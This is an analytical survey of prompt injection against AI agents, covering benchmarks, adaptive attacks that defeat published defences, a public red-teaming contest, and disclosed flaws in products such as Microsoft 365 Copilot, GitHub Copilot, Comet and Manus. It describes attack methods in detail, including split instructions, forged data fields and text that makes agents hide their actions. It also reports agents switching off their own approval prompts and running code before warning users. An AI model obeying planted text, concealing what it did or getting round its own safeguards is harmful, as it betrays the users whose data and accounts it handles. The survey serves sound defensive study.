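Whether an attacker gets the data also depends on the network the agent runs on. In INFUSE, stolen data never leaves the test environment. A company's network might block the same upload, so the attacker would get nothing even though the agent misbehaved. Other companies let their agents connect to any address.

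### Are more capable models safer?

Nguyen and colleagues compared attack success with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. Attacks tended to succeed less often against models with higher scores, but the correlation was weak (−0.28). Exam scores account for only about 8% of the variation in attack success (the square of −0.28), so the problem might not shrink by itself as models improve.

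Their plot covers 16 of the 19 models. If these are independent draws, a standard calculation puts the true correlation between about −0.68 and +0.25, a range that includes both a strong protective effect and a slight harmful one. The plot omits GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, which tied with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for the best utility on clean tasks.

A more capable model may be better at noticing that a request doesn't belong, but it's also better at carrying the request out. Less capable models aren't reliably safe either. Llama 3.2 3B completed only 17.5% of clean tasks, yet the judge found it compromised in 29.9% of attacked runs. Resistance also depends on how developers train a model to handle planted instructions, which an academic exam doesn't measure.

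Newer models are not always safer than older ones from the same developer. Attack success fell from 26.3% for GPT-5 to 12.6% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 17.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Between those two Gemini models, utility on clean tasks also rose, from 67.5% to 92.5%. Companies have already replaced many of the models in INFUSE, so a buyer would need to test the current model.

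### When the attack text never changes

INFUSE's 56 attacks and AgentDojo's built-in attack are fixed texts, so a defence that blocks them may still miss the same requests worded differently.

Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to measure this gap. For each attacker's goal, a language model has six rounds to rewrite the planted text. It receives each version's success rate but has no access to the agent or the defence. In their most striking example, the agent ran GPT-4o-mini behind PIGuard, a guard model built to detect injections. AgentDojo's built-in attack never succeeded against this agent, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against DataFilter, which removes suspicious text, rewriting raised the success rate from 12.6% to 33.4%.

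PIGuard also removed harmless text that agents needed, which cut the share of clean tasks they completed by a quarter to a half on every model. A developer who looked only at the attack success rate on the built-in attack would have chosen a defence that broke much of the product and still let many attacks through.

Attack success also depends on how precisely the user words the request. Ma and colleagues distinguished requests that specify the action and all its details, requests that leave some details to a document (such as paying a bill whose amount is in a file), and requests that leave the action itself to a document (such as doing everything on a to-do list). With no defence, the built-in attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the request left the action to a document, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two groups. With PIGuard in place, the rewritten attacks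 succeeded in 54.2% of cases where the request left the action to a document and 17.3% of cases where it specified everything.

This is because an attack on a to-do list can look like an ordinary item, and the user has asked the agent to do the items. Users delegate this way to avoid spelling everything out, so agents are most exposed when handling the requests that make them most useful. Three designs that restrict the agent's actions kept the attack success rate at or below 11% for every kind of request.

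### Tampering with the user's own task

In most benchmarks, the attacker wants the agent to do something unrelated to the user's request. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that leave the task in place and corrupt its result. In one case, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false claim that raises the refund to $1,074.99.

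The benchmark has 90 such cases, set in an office, an open-source software project and an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers wrote up to six types of planted text with the same harmful goal. One type states the attacker's objective, so some of the attacks do contain an instruction. The others misstate the rules, the available actions, the consequences, the current facts or the meaning of a figure. For example, the buyer might claim that the system can't process a refund below $1,074.99.

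Across five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time on average, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. False rules succeeded most often, at 21.2%, while stated objectives succeeded 15.0% of the time. These attacks are easier for an agent to resist than the false approval that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian described, because the user has told the agent which record to trust and the agent can read that record.

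Defences that search for commands were least effective against false facts. Zhang and colleagues tested the component of the DRIFT defence that removes text resembling a conflicting instruction. It reduced the success rate of injections that stated an objective to 2.4%, but those that made false claims about the current facts still succeeded 12.1% of the time. With Progent, which limits the agent to tool calls that fit a policy, the average success rate was 15.4%. In a refund task, the user has asked for the payment, so the harmful call uses a permitted tool and differs from the correct call only in the amount.

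A company's agent could get an excellent score against AgentDojo's built-in attack and still be vulnerable to this kind of fraud. The attackers in these cases are vendors, buyers and outside contributors whose documents the agent has to read as part of its job.

### Attacks that the final reply leaves out

An attack does more damage if nobody notices it, but the attack success rate doesn't measure whether the user finds out. Lee and colleagues therefore sorted the successful attacks on AgentDojo by whether the agent's final reply disclosed them. They had GPT-4o compare each reply with the user's task and the attacker's goal.

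On Llama 3.3 70B, two attacks had almost the same overall success rate, the usual measure of how dangerous an attack is, at 32.1% and 32.5%. The first succeeded without disclosure in only 2.6% of all runs, compared with 23.8% for the second, so a user would have had a chance to catch most of the first attack's successes.

The difference is what the agent does after carrying out the attacker's instruction, because its final reply tends to describe its latest work. In 2,087 successful runs with existing attacks, the agent went back to the user's task in 67.7% of the undisclosed cases, while 70.9% of the disclosed cases ended with the attacker's task. Lee and colleagues designed the second attack to make the agent return to the user's task. On the four models they tested, it succeeded without being disclosed in 17.9% to 38.5% of runs without a defence.

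These figures cover only the agent's reply. A user could still discover the attack from a bank statement or a folder of sent mail, and an undisclosed attack sometimes leaves the user's task unfinished. But users can't rely on an agent's summary to learn what it did. A separate log of tool calls would include the action that the summary left out.

### Instructions in fragments

A filter that scans a document for a malicious command relies on the whole command being there. In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent would assemble a command from pieces. They split each malicious instruction into two fragments, placed them in a long stretch of harmless text and added a cue to combine them. The cue didn't mention the attacker's goal.

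The researchers tested seven models on 81 combinations of a task and an attacker's goal, using simulated email, Slack and the code-hosting site GitHub. An automated search revised the fragments and the cue after each failure, running the agent up to 129 times per combination. The fragments eventually succeeded in 61.4% of combinations on average, compared with 32.8% for whole instructions under the same kind of search.

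The rate varied widely between models. It was 91.4% for Gemma 4 31B but 8.6% for GPT-5.6-Luna, a later OpenAI model than any in INFUSE. Fragments gave almost no advantage against GPT-4.1, where the rates were 58.0% and 56.8%.

In a further test on four models, fragments succeeded in 75.3% of combinations when placed within the long harmless text, and never without it. Adding the same text to whole instructions didn't help the attacker. When the researchers spread the fragments over separate tool results and added some extra prompting, the average success rate across all seven models was 40.7%. They left tests against stronger defences to future work, so it is still unknown how many of these attacks a good filter would miss.

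The search matters as much as the fragments, since fixed fragments from earlier work, with no search to improve them, succeeded in 5.1% of combinations. The 61.4% rate is also not directly comparable to INFUSE's 19.6%, because it includes every combination in which at least one of up to 129 runs reached the goal.

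## Adaptive attacks and public competitions: what happens when attackers adjust

Developers have to release a defence before attackers try to get past it. Attackers can then practise on the product and keep rewording the planted text until something works. A defence that stops every attack on a published list may only recognise those attacks, as PIGuard's failure against AutoDojo's rewritten attacks showed.

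Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a principle that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out for ciphers in 1883. Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers from altered images often did not make this assumption, and others regularly broke their defences with variants of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that language model researchers have repeated the mistake. Their team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. The designers of most of these had reported attack success rates near zero.

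### Defences applied to the model or its input

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text and tells the model how to treat each. Microsoft uses spotlighting commercially, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it.

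Other defences train the model itself. One approach teaches it an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank anything a tool returns. StruQ (short for "structured queries") gives the model one slot for instructions and another for data, then fine-tunes it on examples where the data contains a command and the right answer ignores it. This imitates the parameterised query, but relies on the model learning to respect the slots. SecAlign shows the model pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and trains it to prefer the first. Meta SecAlign, which did fairly well on INFUSE's fixed attacks, comes from this line of work.

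Detectors, the guard models of earlier sections, check text for attacks without changing the agent's model. Most are small classifiers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. If a detector flags a text, the application withholds it or refuses the request.

A fourth group of defenses relies on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from planted text, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

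### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues' attacks all follow the same loop: write a candidate text, try it, score the result and use the score to write a better one. They ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to change.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attacks, rewarding it when they work.
- Search keeps the most promising texts and has a language model produce variations on them.
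- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and checked the successes by hand. Ten of the 12 defences address prompt injection.

| Defence | Type | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
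| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

Before the attacker adapted, attack success rates on AgentDojo were as low as 1% for the two prompt defences and 2% for Meta SecAlign. The remaining two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaking, and attacks on them succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

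Many of the winning texts were unremarkable. One that got past the Protect AI detector was a note saying that a new company policy required anyone who reschedules a meeting to also delete a certain file. A detector cannot check whether such a policy exists, and if it flagged every note of this kind, it would block a lot of real office mail. Another text, which beat prompt sandwiching, presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the user's request doesn't help here, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request. GPT-5 often made the same mistake in INFUSE.

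The successful attacks on the trained models mostly imitated system-level instructions. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model can internally represent text as coming from a trusted speaker if it sounds like one. A conditional attack defeated MELON. The planted text included an instruction to ignore the malicious part if the system was only summarising the text. The harmful tool call then appeared only in the first run, so MELON found no match.

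### How to read these rates

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power and many tries, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. A rate of 96% therefore does not mean that 96% of planted emails would work. They also warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, since they tested each one using its designer's own procedure.

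An attack's success also depends on what the attacker can observe. The search attack on the detectors used each detector's confidence score to identify rewordings that came closer to passing. Ma and colleagues' attacker, which received only each version's success rate, got past PIGuard 28.0% of the time, compared with 71% for the search attack. The agents ran on different models, which may explain some of the gap. Even if a company hides the score, it can't easily keep attackers from learning whether an attack worked.

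On a subset of the scenarios and defences, the automated search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every case, even with limited feedback. A defence that withstands an automated attack may therefore still fail against human attackers. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they're easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

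### Retests in 2026

In *CODEL*, a later retest, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 of AgentDojo's attacks by hand, without a search or a large budget. They kept the attacker's goal, the position of the text and the target tool, but worked the goal into a plausible sequence of tasks, so that the agent made several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one.

Changing only the wording and timing raised the attack success rate from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign, from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a guard that checks the agent's steps. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 48 cases, and the rise for Meta SecAlign was from three successes to ten. The rates are also far below Nasr and colleagues' 96%, as expected from a single round of rewriting.

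Yang and colleagues' own defence, CODEL, trains the model against an attacker that keeps searching for attacks that still work. They report that it cut the average attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, and that agents still completed 77.9% of clean tasks. Nasr and colleagues credit only this kind of training with making image classifiers meaningfully more robust, and then only against the kinds of attack included in the training. However, CODEL's results come from its designers, and the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* also did well in their designers' tests.

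### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran a three-week public contest to see how well people could attack leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded.

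The agent called tools, such as those for email or shopping, in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a graphical screen with a mouse and keyboard in eight. Each scenario began partway through a conversation. The participant filled in one piece of outside content, such as the body of an email or a comment in a file, and the agent took its next turn. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. The participant's goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

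To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it in the final reply. A script checked for the action, and a language model checked for the concealment. Seven scenarios used only the script and two used only the language model. The concealment condition reflects the fact that few users read the full log of tool calls.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic's smaller models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. Attacks succeeded more often in scenarios with simulated tools (4.82%) than in those involving screens (3.13%) or code (2.51%). The coding scenarios used real transcripts, which may have looked more like the models' safety training.

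These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attacks that were also concealed from the user. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those cases also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of harmful actions passed the check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. Attacks that fail the check can still cause harm, such as financial loss, even if the user finds out afterwards.

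### What made the competition easier or harder than real life

The participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which tool call they had to trigger. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off any filters on their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn.

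The competition's success rates average over all participants, including beginners, and over all attempts, including those that participants never submitted for judging. A skilled attacker should succeed more often, so "upper bound" is too strong a term for these rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, about nine times the rate against that model in the competition.

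The rate per attempt also doesn't show how many scenarios participants eventually solved. They found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35.1%), and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These shares are closer to what Nasr and colleagues measured, so the gap between the two studies looks much smaller.

Ten of the 13 models ran with extended reasoning switched off, so they answered without first writing out a chain of thought. It isn't clear whether this raised or lowered the attack success rates. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, 30% worked with reasoning on and 35% with it off. In Anthropic's later tests of Claude Opus 4.8, reasoning made the model harder to attack in coding but easier to attack in a browser.

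The paper's co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and the British and American government institutes that test AI. Anthropic proposed the competition, and its models had the three lowest rates among those the paper discusses individually. Some features of the design limit the room for bias. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, and a script checked the harmful action in nearly every scenario. Most models also faced a similar number of participants, between 130 and 160.

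### Attacks that work on several models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models tested in it and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest, was vulnerable to 16% of them, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Attacks that worked on a resistant model were the most likely to work on others. The 44 that worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could therefore do well by developing attacks against the most resistant one.

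The most versatile attack told the model that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical versions, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues think this points to a weakness in how developers generally train models to follow instructions. It also means that one skilled person can supply the attack to many unskilled people, who need to change only a few words for each new target.

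Participants also wrote fake reasoning into their texts to imitate the model's own thoughts. This was the most successful of 27 general strategies, but it worked in only 4.3% of attempts. It may have worked only because the models had no reasoning of their own.

### How many attempts an attacker needs

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

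1 − (1 − p)^n

Setting this probability to one half gives n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). At Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, the attacker needs about 8. Sending 139 emails costs almost nothing, so on this calculation even the best model in the competition offers little protection against a patient attacker.

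Measured results differ from what the formula predicts. The Decoder reports results for repeated attempts against Opus 4.5 in Gray Swan's other test, and VentureBeat reports them for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operates a graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model and number of attempts | One attempt | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
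| Opus 4.6, 200 attempts | 17.8% | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 has an extreme example. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operated a screen. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54%), all of them in the same scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

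A real attacker can exploit this unevenness by finding the weak spot and concentrating on it. Attackers also learn from failures and can reuse a text that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, so the chance of success against a second victim may be 50% rather than 0.5%. An attacker who puts the text on a public web page gets a new attempt every time an agent reads it.

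Defenders also benefit because repeated failures can expose an attacker, and most attackers can't see the conversation or test their text on the real target. The formula therefore can't predict how long a particular product will resist attack.

### What developers report about newer models

Anthropic accepts Nasr and colleagues' criticism of fixed tests and cites it in the Opus 5 system card. To test coding and screen use, Anthropic used Shade, an attack program from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insight. For browsing, it used attacks by professional testers. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended reasoning, and the scenario counts include any scenario in which at least one attack succeeded.

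| Setting | Attempts | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Operating a screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | No successes |

The safeguard in the first two settings is a set of probes that inspect tool outputs and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The browsing test used "auto mode", which adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. An attacker then has to write text that gets past the probes and leads to an action that gets past the classifier.

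The last result led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but the result depends on auto mode being on. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, at the standard 95% confidence level. More importantly, Anthropic doesn't say whether the testers could adapt their attacks to auto mode, which is how Nasr and colleagues got past combinations of guardrails. Unlike a stack of text detectors, auto mode also checks the action, so it may hold up better, but this result alone doesn't show that it would.

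The coding test has a similar limitation. Anthropic had Shade practise against earlier models in the same 40 scenarios and then used it on Opus 5. An attacker that had practised against Opus 5 itself would probably have done better.

Anthropic also compared models from several companies, using attacks from a later Gray Swan round with 28 new scenarios. It chose 1,130 attacks that worked on many models and estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three related OpenAI models. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards, which shouldn't have favoured Claude. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it used a fixed set of attacks that weren't adapted to each model.

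Luna, the least resistant of the three OpenAI models, had a rate of 43.9%. Yet it withstood most of the attacks in *Divide and Inject*, so a model's rank depends on which attacks are tested.

The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test, without the safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, describes a similar improvement in the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku 5.5 came close to the leading models against adaptive attackers, though it did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark.

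### How far robustness has improved

The clearest progress is between successive models in the same test. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate per attempt without safeguards fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding, from 7.14% to 0.54% in screen-based tasks and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. Drops this large are unlikely to be noise, and they came from changes to the model itself.

Progress is uneven across companies and tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.5, in the 15-attempt comparison (20.0% and 20.8%). Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, had a rate of 0.45% in coding but 29.7% in browsing without safeguards. A buyer who read only the coding result would badly misjudge a browser agent built on the model. In writing about the Opus 4.8 card, VentureBeat said that other developers don't break down their results by setting this way.

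Outsiders have had less chance to test the newest models. Anthropic used to report the results of a bug bounty in which participants attack its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published that model's system card.

Attacking the best models now takes more skill or more attempts than it did a year ago, which probably deters people who copy an attack from the internet. It is less of an obstacle to someone with time and a particular target. An attacker that had practised on older models broke Opus 5 in four of the 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts, even with probes on.

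## Case reports: flaws found in deployed agents

A case report describes a flaw in a product that people were already using, whereas benchmarks and competitions mostly use simulated mailboxes, shops and code projects. Usually a security researcher finds a way to attack the product, tells its maker privately, and publishes the details once there is a fix.

One such report proves that planted text could cause harm in a shipped product, despite any filters its maker had switched on. It can't show how often criminals use the same attack or what a typical victim loses. Researchers also choose which products to examine and rarely publish failed attempts, so a product with many reports may simply have attracted more researchers. Except for two cryptocurrency cases near the end, all the cases below are researchers' demonstrations.

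### EchoLeak: an email nobody had to open

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email from outside a company could make Copilot leak this material. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards:

1. The attacker phrased the instructions as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag the email.
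2. The employee later asked Copilot a question, and Copilot fetched the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot put sensitive details from those documents into the web address of an image, and included the image in its answer. A filter removed links to outside sites, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's app tried to load the image. A browser rule blocked images from unknown sites, so the attacker routed the request through a Microsoft Teams service that the rule allowed.

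The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, although the attack only works if the victim asks Copilot a question that leads it to fetch the email.

More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the flaw exposed many people. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement, and knew of no attacks on customers. Its severity scores, which measure potential rather than actual harm, were 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

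EchoLeak was a demonstration with no victims, and Copilot had already had a similar flaw, so Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call it the first known instance of someone "weaponizing" prompt injection to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack, reported to Microsoft in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The user still had to click that link, while EchoLeak required no click.

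A related attack, ShadowLeak, extracted data by a different route. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and can connect to Gmail. Hidden text in an email led the agent to collect data from the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

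### GitHub Copilot: from text to a running program

In 2025, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, asked for approval before running a command but could change files in a project without asking. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option that turned off all approval requests, so Copilot could turn them off itself.

In *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger describes planting instructions in a source code file and then asking Copilot about the file. Copilot turned off approvals in the settings, which took effect immediately, and ran a command he had chosen. The command opened the calculator, a common harmless way to show that an attack works. In another demonstration, he installed malware that put the computer under remote control. The planted text could also have come from a web page or a bug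 report. A version in invisible characters was much less reliable, and models often refused it.

Attackers who can run programs on a developer's computer can steal data by any of the usual methods, without using the model.

Because the agent could edit its own settings, permission to write files amounted to permission to do anything. Neither permission looked dangerous by itself, since a coding assistant has to write files and the risky step required approval. Rehberger had found the same pattern in Amp, another coding agent. A developer who applies least privilege therefore has to consider what else each permission makes possible.

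Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and at least one other researcher reported it independently. Microsoft, which was already tracking the issue, released a fix in August. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes an August assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". The fix may have been incomplete. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773*, a page that collects posts about the flaw, quotes a researcher who wrote in November 2025 that he had bypassed the August fix and that Microsoft had since released another.

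GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested Copilot with several models. The Stack reports that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted his attacks best but that he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that users would have to keep checking what the model does.

### WhatsApp: a poisoned tool description

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed how an attacker could use the description of an MCP tool to steal a user's WhatsApp messages.

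A user's agent was connected to WhatsApp and to an attacker's server, which offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. After the user approved this tool, the server replaced its description with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. When the user next asked the agent to send a message, it sent the message history to the attacker's number. An approval box appeared, but the stolen text was outside the part the user could see.

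The attack didn't require the agent to use the attacker's tool, because the tool's description affected the agent as soon as it entered the context window. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, since the agent read the messages after decryption and sent them from the user's own account. The demonstration exploited a design weakness in how agents use MCP, so no single company could fix it for everyone. An application can at least save the description the user approved and ask for approval again if it changes.

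Skills, which are written instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task, have a similar weakness. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that a skill's description can state one purpose while the file contains instructions for another. In January 2026, days after Anthropic launched its office agent Claude Cowork, the security firm PromptArmor used a skill file to make the agent leak a user's files. The attack is one of 36 cases that Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) collect in *The Promptware Kill Chain*.

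### PleaseFix: a calendar invite and an unlocked password manager

Comet, a web browser from Perplexity, has a built-in agent that works in the same browser where the user has already logged in to email, shops and banks. On 3 March 2026, Zenity Labs (2026) disclosed a group of flaws in browsers with built-in agents, which it named PleaseFix and which included two attacks on Comet.

In the first attack, the attacker sends a calendar invite containing planted text, and the user asks Comet to accept it. The agent then reads files on the user's computer and sends their contents to the attacker, while giving the user the expected reply. In the second, the agent opens the user's password manager, 1Password, and takes stored passwords or gives the attacker the whole account. The attack doesn't depend on a flaw in 1Password. The user has unlocked the vault, so the agent can open it as the user could,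 which makes this a textbook example of the confused deputy problem.

Perplexity fixed the problem in Comet before the disclosure, though it seems to have needed two attempts. Zenity reported the flaws on 22 October 2025 and bypassed a first fix dated 23 January 2026, according to Particle.news' summary of press coverage, *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. 1Password added options that make its extension harder to misuse, but The Decoder noted that users had to switch on some of the protections themselves, so the default configuration remained exposed.

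Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury calls PleaseFix "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems". Zenity sells protection for such systems, so it has a commercial interest in this view. He is probably right that it will still be possible to confuse the agent's model. But the damage was more avoidable, because an agent doesn't need to read local files to accept an invite. Without that access, the first attack would have failed whatever the model did.

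### Manus: a warning that came too late

Manus is a general-purpose agent that can connect to a user's Gmail and run code on a remote server. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that in 2026 the security firm Salt Labs sent it emails with hidden instructions. Manus flagged the first emails as malicious and told the user, but the researchers noticed that it had started to follow the instructions and stopped only when a safety mechanism recognised the action as dangerous.

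They therefore looked for an action that the mechanism wouldn't recognise in time, and chose an obscure way of writing JavaScript with only a few different characters. Manus tried to decode the text and ran the code in the process. It warned the user only afterwards.

Salt Labs' test showed that text in an email could become a running program. The code was a harmless statement, and it ran on Manus's server, not on the user's computer. The test did not show what an attacker could have stolen, which depends on what the server could reach. Rehberger's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*, on Embrace The Red, describes an earlier demonstration in which planted text made Manus put its internal code editor online and give the attacker the password.

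Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says the attack no longer works. A test that measured only whether Manus had detected the attack would have counted this as a success for the defence.

### Forging the facts an agent relies on

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that forge the information around an instruction, whereas each attack described so far planted an instruction.

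When a tool returns an email, the result has several fields. The email service fills in the sender's address, so the agent has some reason to trust it, while the sender can write anything in the body. Choi and colleagues call these trusted data, T, and untrusted data, U. With the developer's and user's instructions I and the attacker's text A, the model receives

LLM(I, T, U + A)

In an ordinary injection, the model responds roughly as if A were part of the instructions:

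LLM(I + A, T, U)

In agent data injection, it responds as if A were part of the trusted data:

LLM(I, T + A, U)

The agent keeps working on the user's task, but with false information. For example, an email body might contain what looks like the end of that email and the start of another one from the user's colleague Alice. The agent then treats the second email as if Alice wrote it.

Punctuation such as quotation marks and brackets separates the fields in a record. An ordinary program recognizes only the exact marks, so developers can protect it by marking any quotation marks in a stranger's text as plain text. A language model also accepts similar punctuation. Forged records using marks that a program would ignore fooled GPT-5.2 in 41.8% of tests. Forged records using dollar signs in place of quotation marks fooled it in 38.8%.

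Choi and colleagues used this against products in three ways:

- **A fake button.** Browser agents number the buttons on a page. A stranger's product review contained a line that looked like a "Read More" button but had the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent that was summarising reviews clicked on it and bought the product. This worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser.
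- **A fake author.** A developer asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended in an online discussion. A stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment, from the maintainer, with a harmful command. The agent ran the command on the developer's computer.
- **A fake history.** A stranger proposed a change to a project's code. The description contained a forged record of the agent having already fetched the code and found it harmless. The agent accepted the real, malicious code without reading it.

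The last two attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. By default, all three ask the user before running a command, and Claude in Chrome asks before it clicks. But the approval box in Claude in Chrome didn't show which button the agent was about to press, and the coding agents justified their commands with the forged facts. Choi and colleagues expect that users would approve these requests, which seems likely, but they didn't test this with users.

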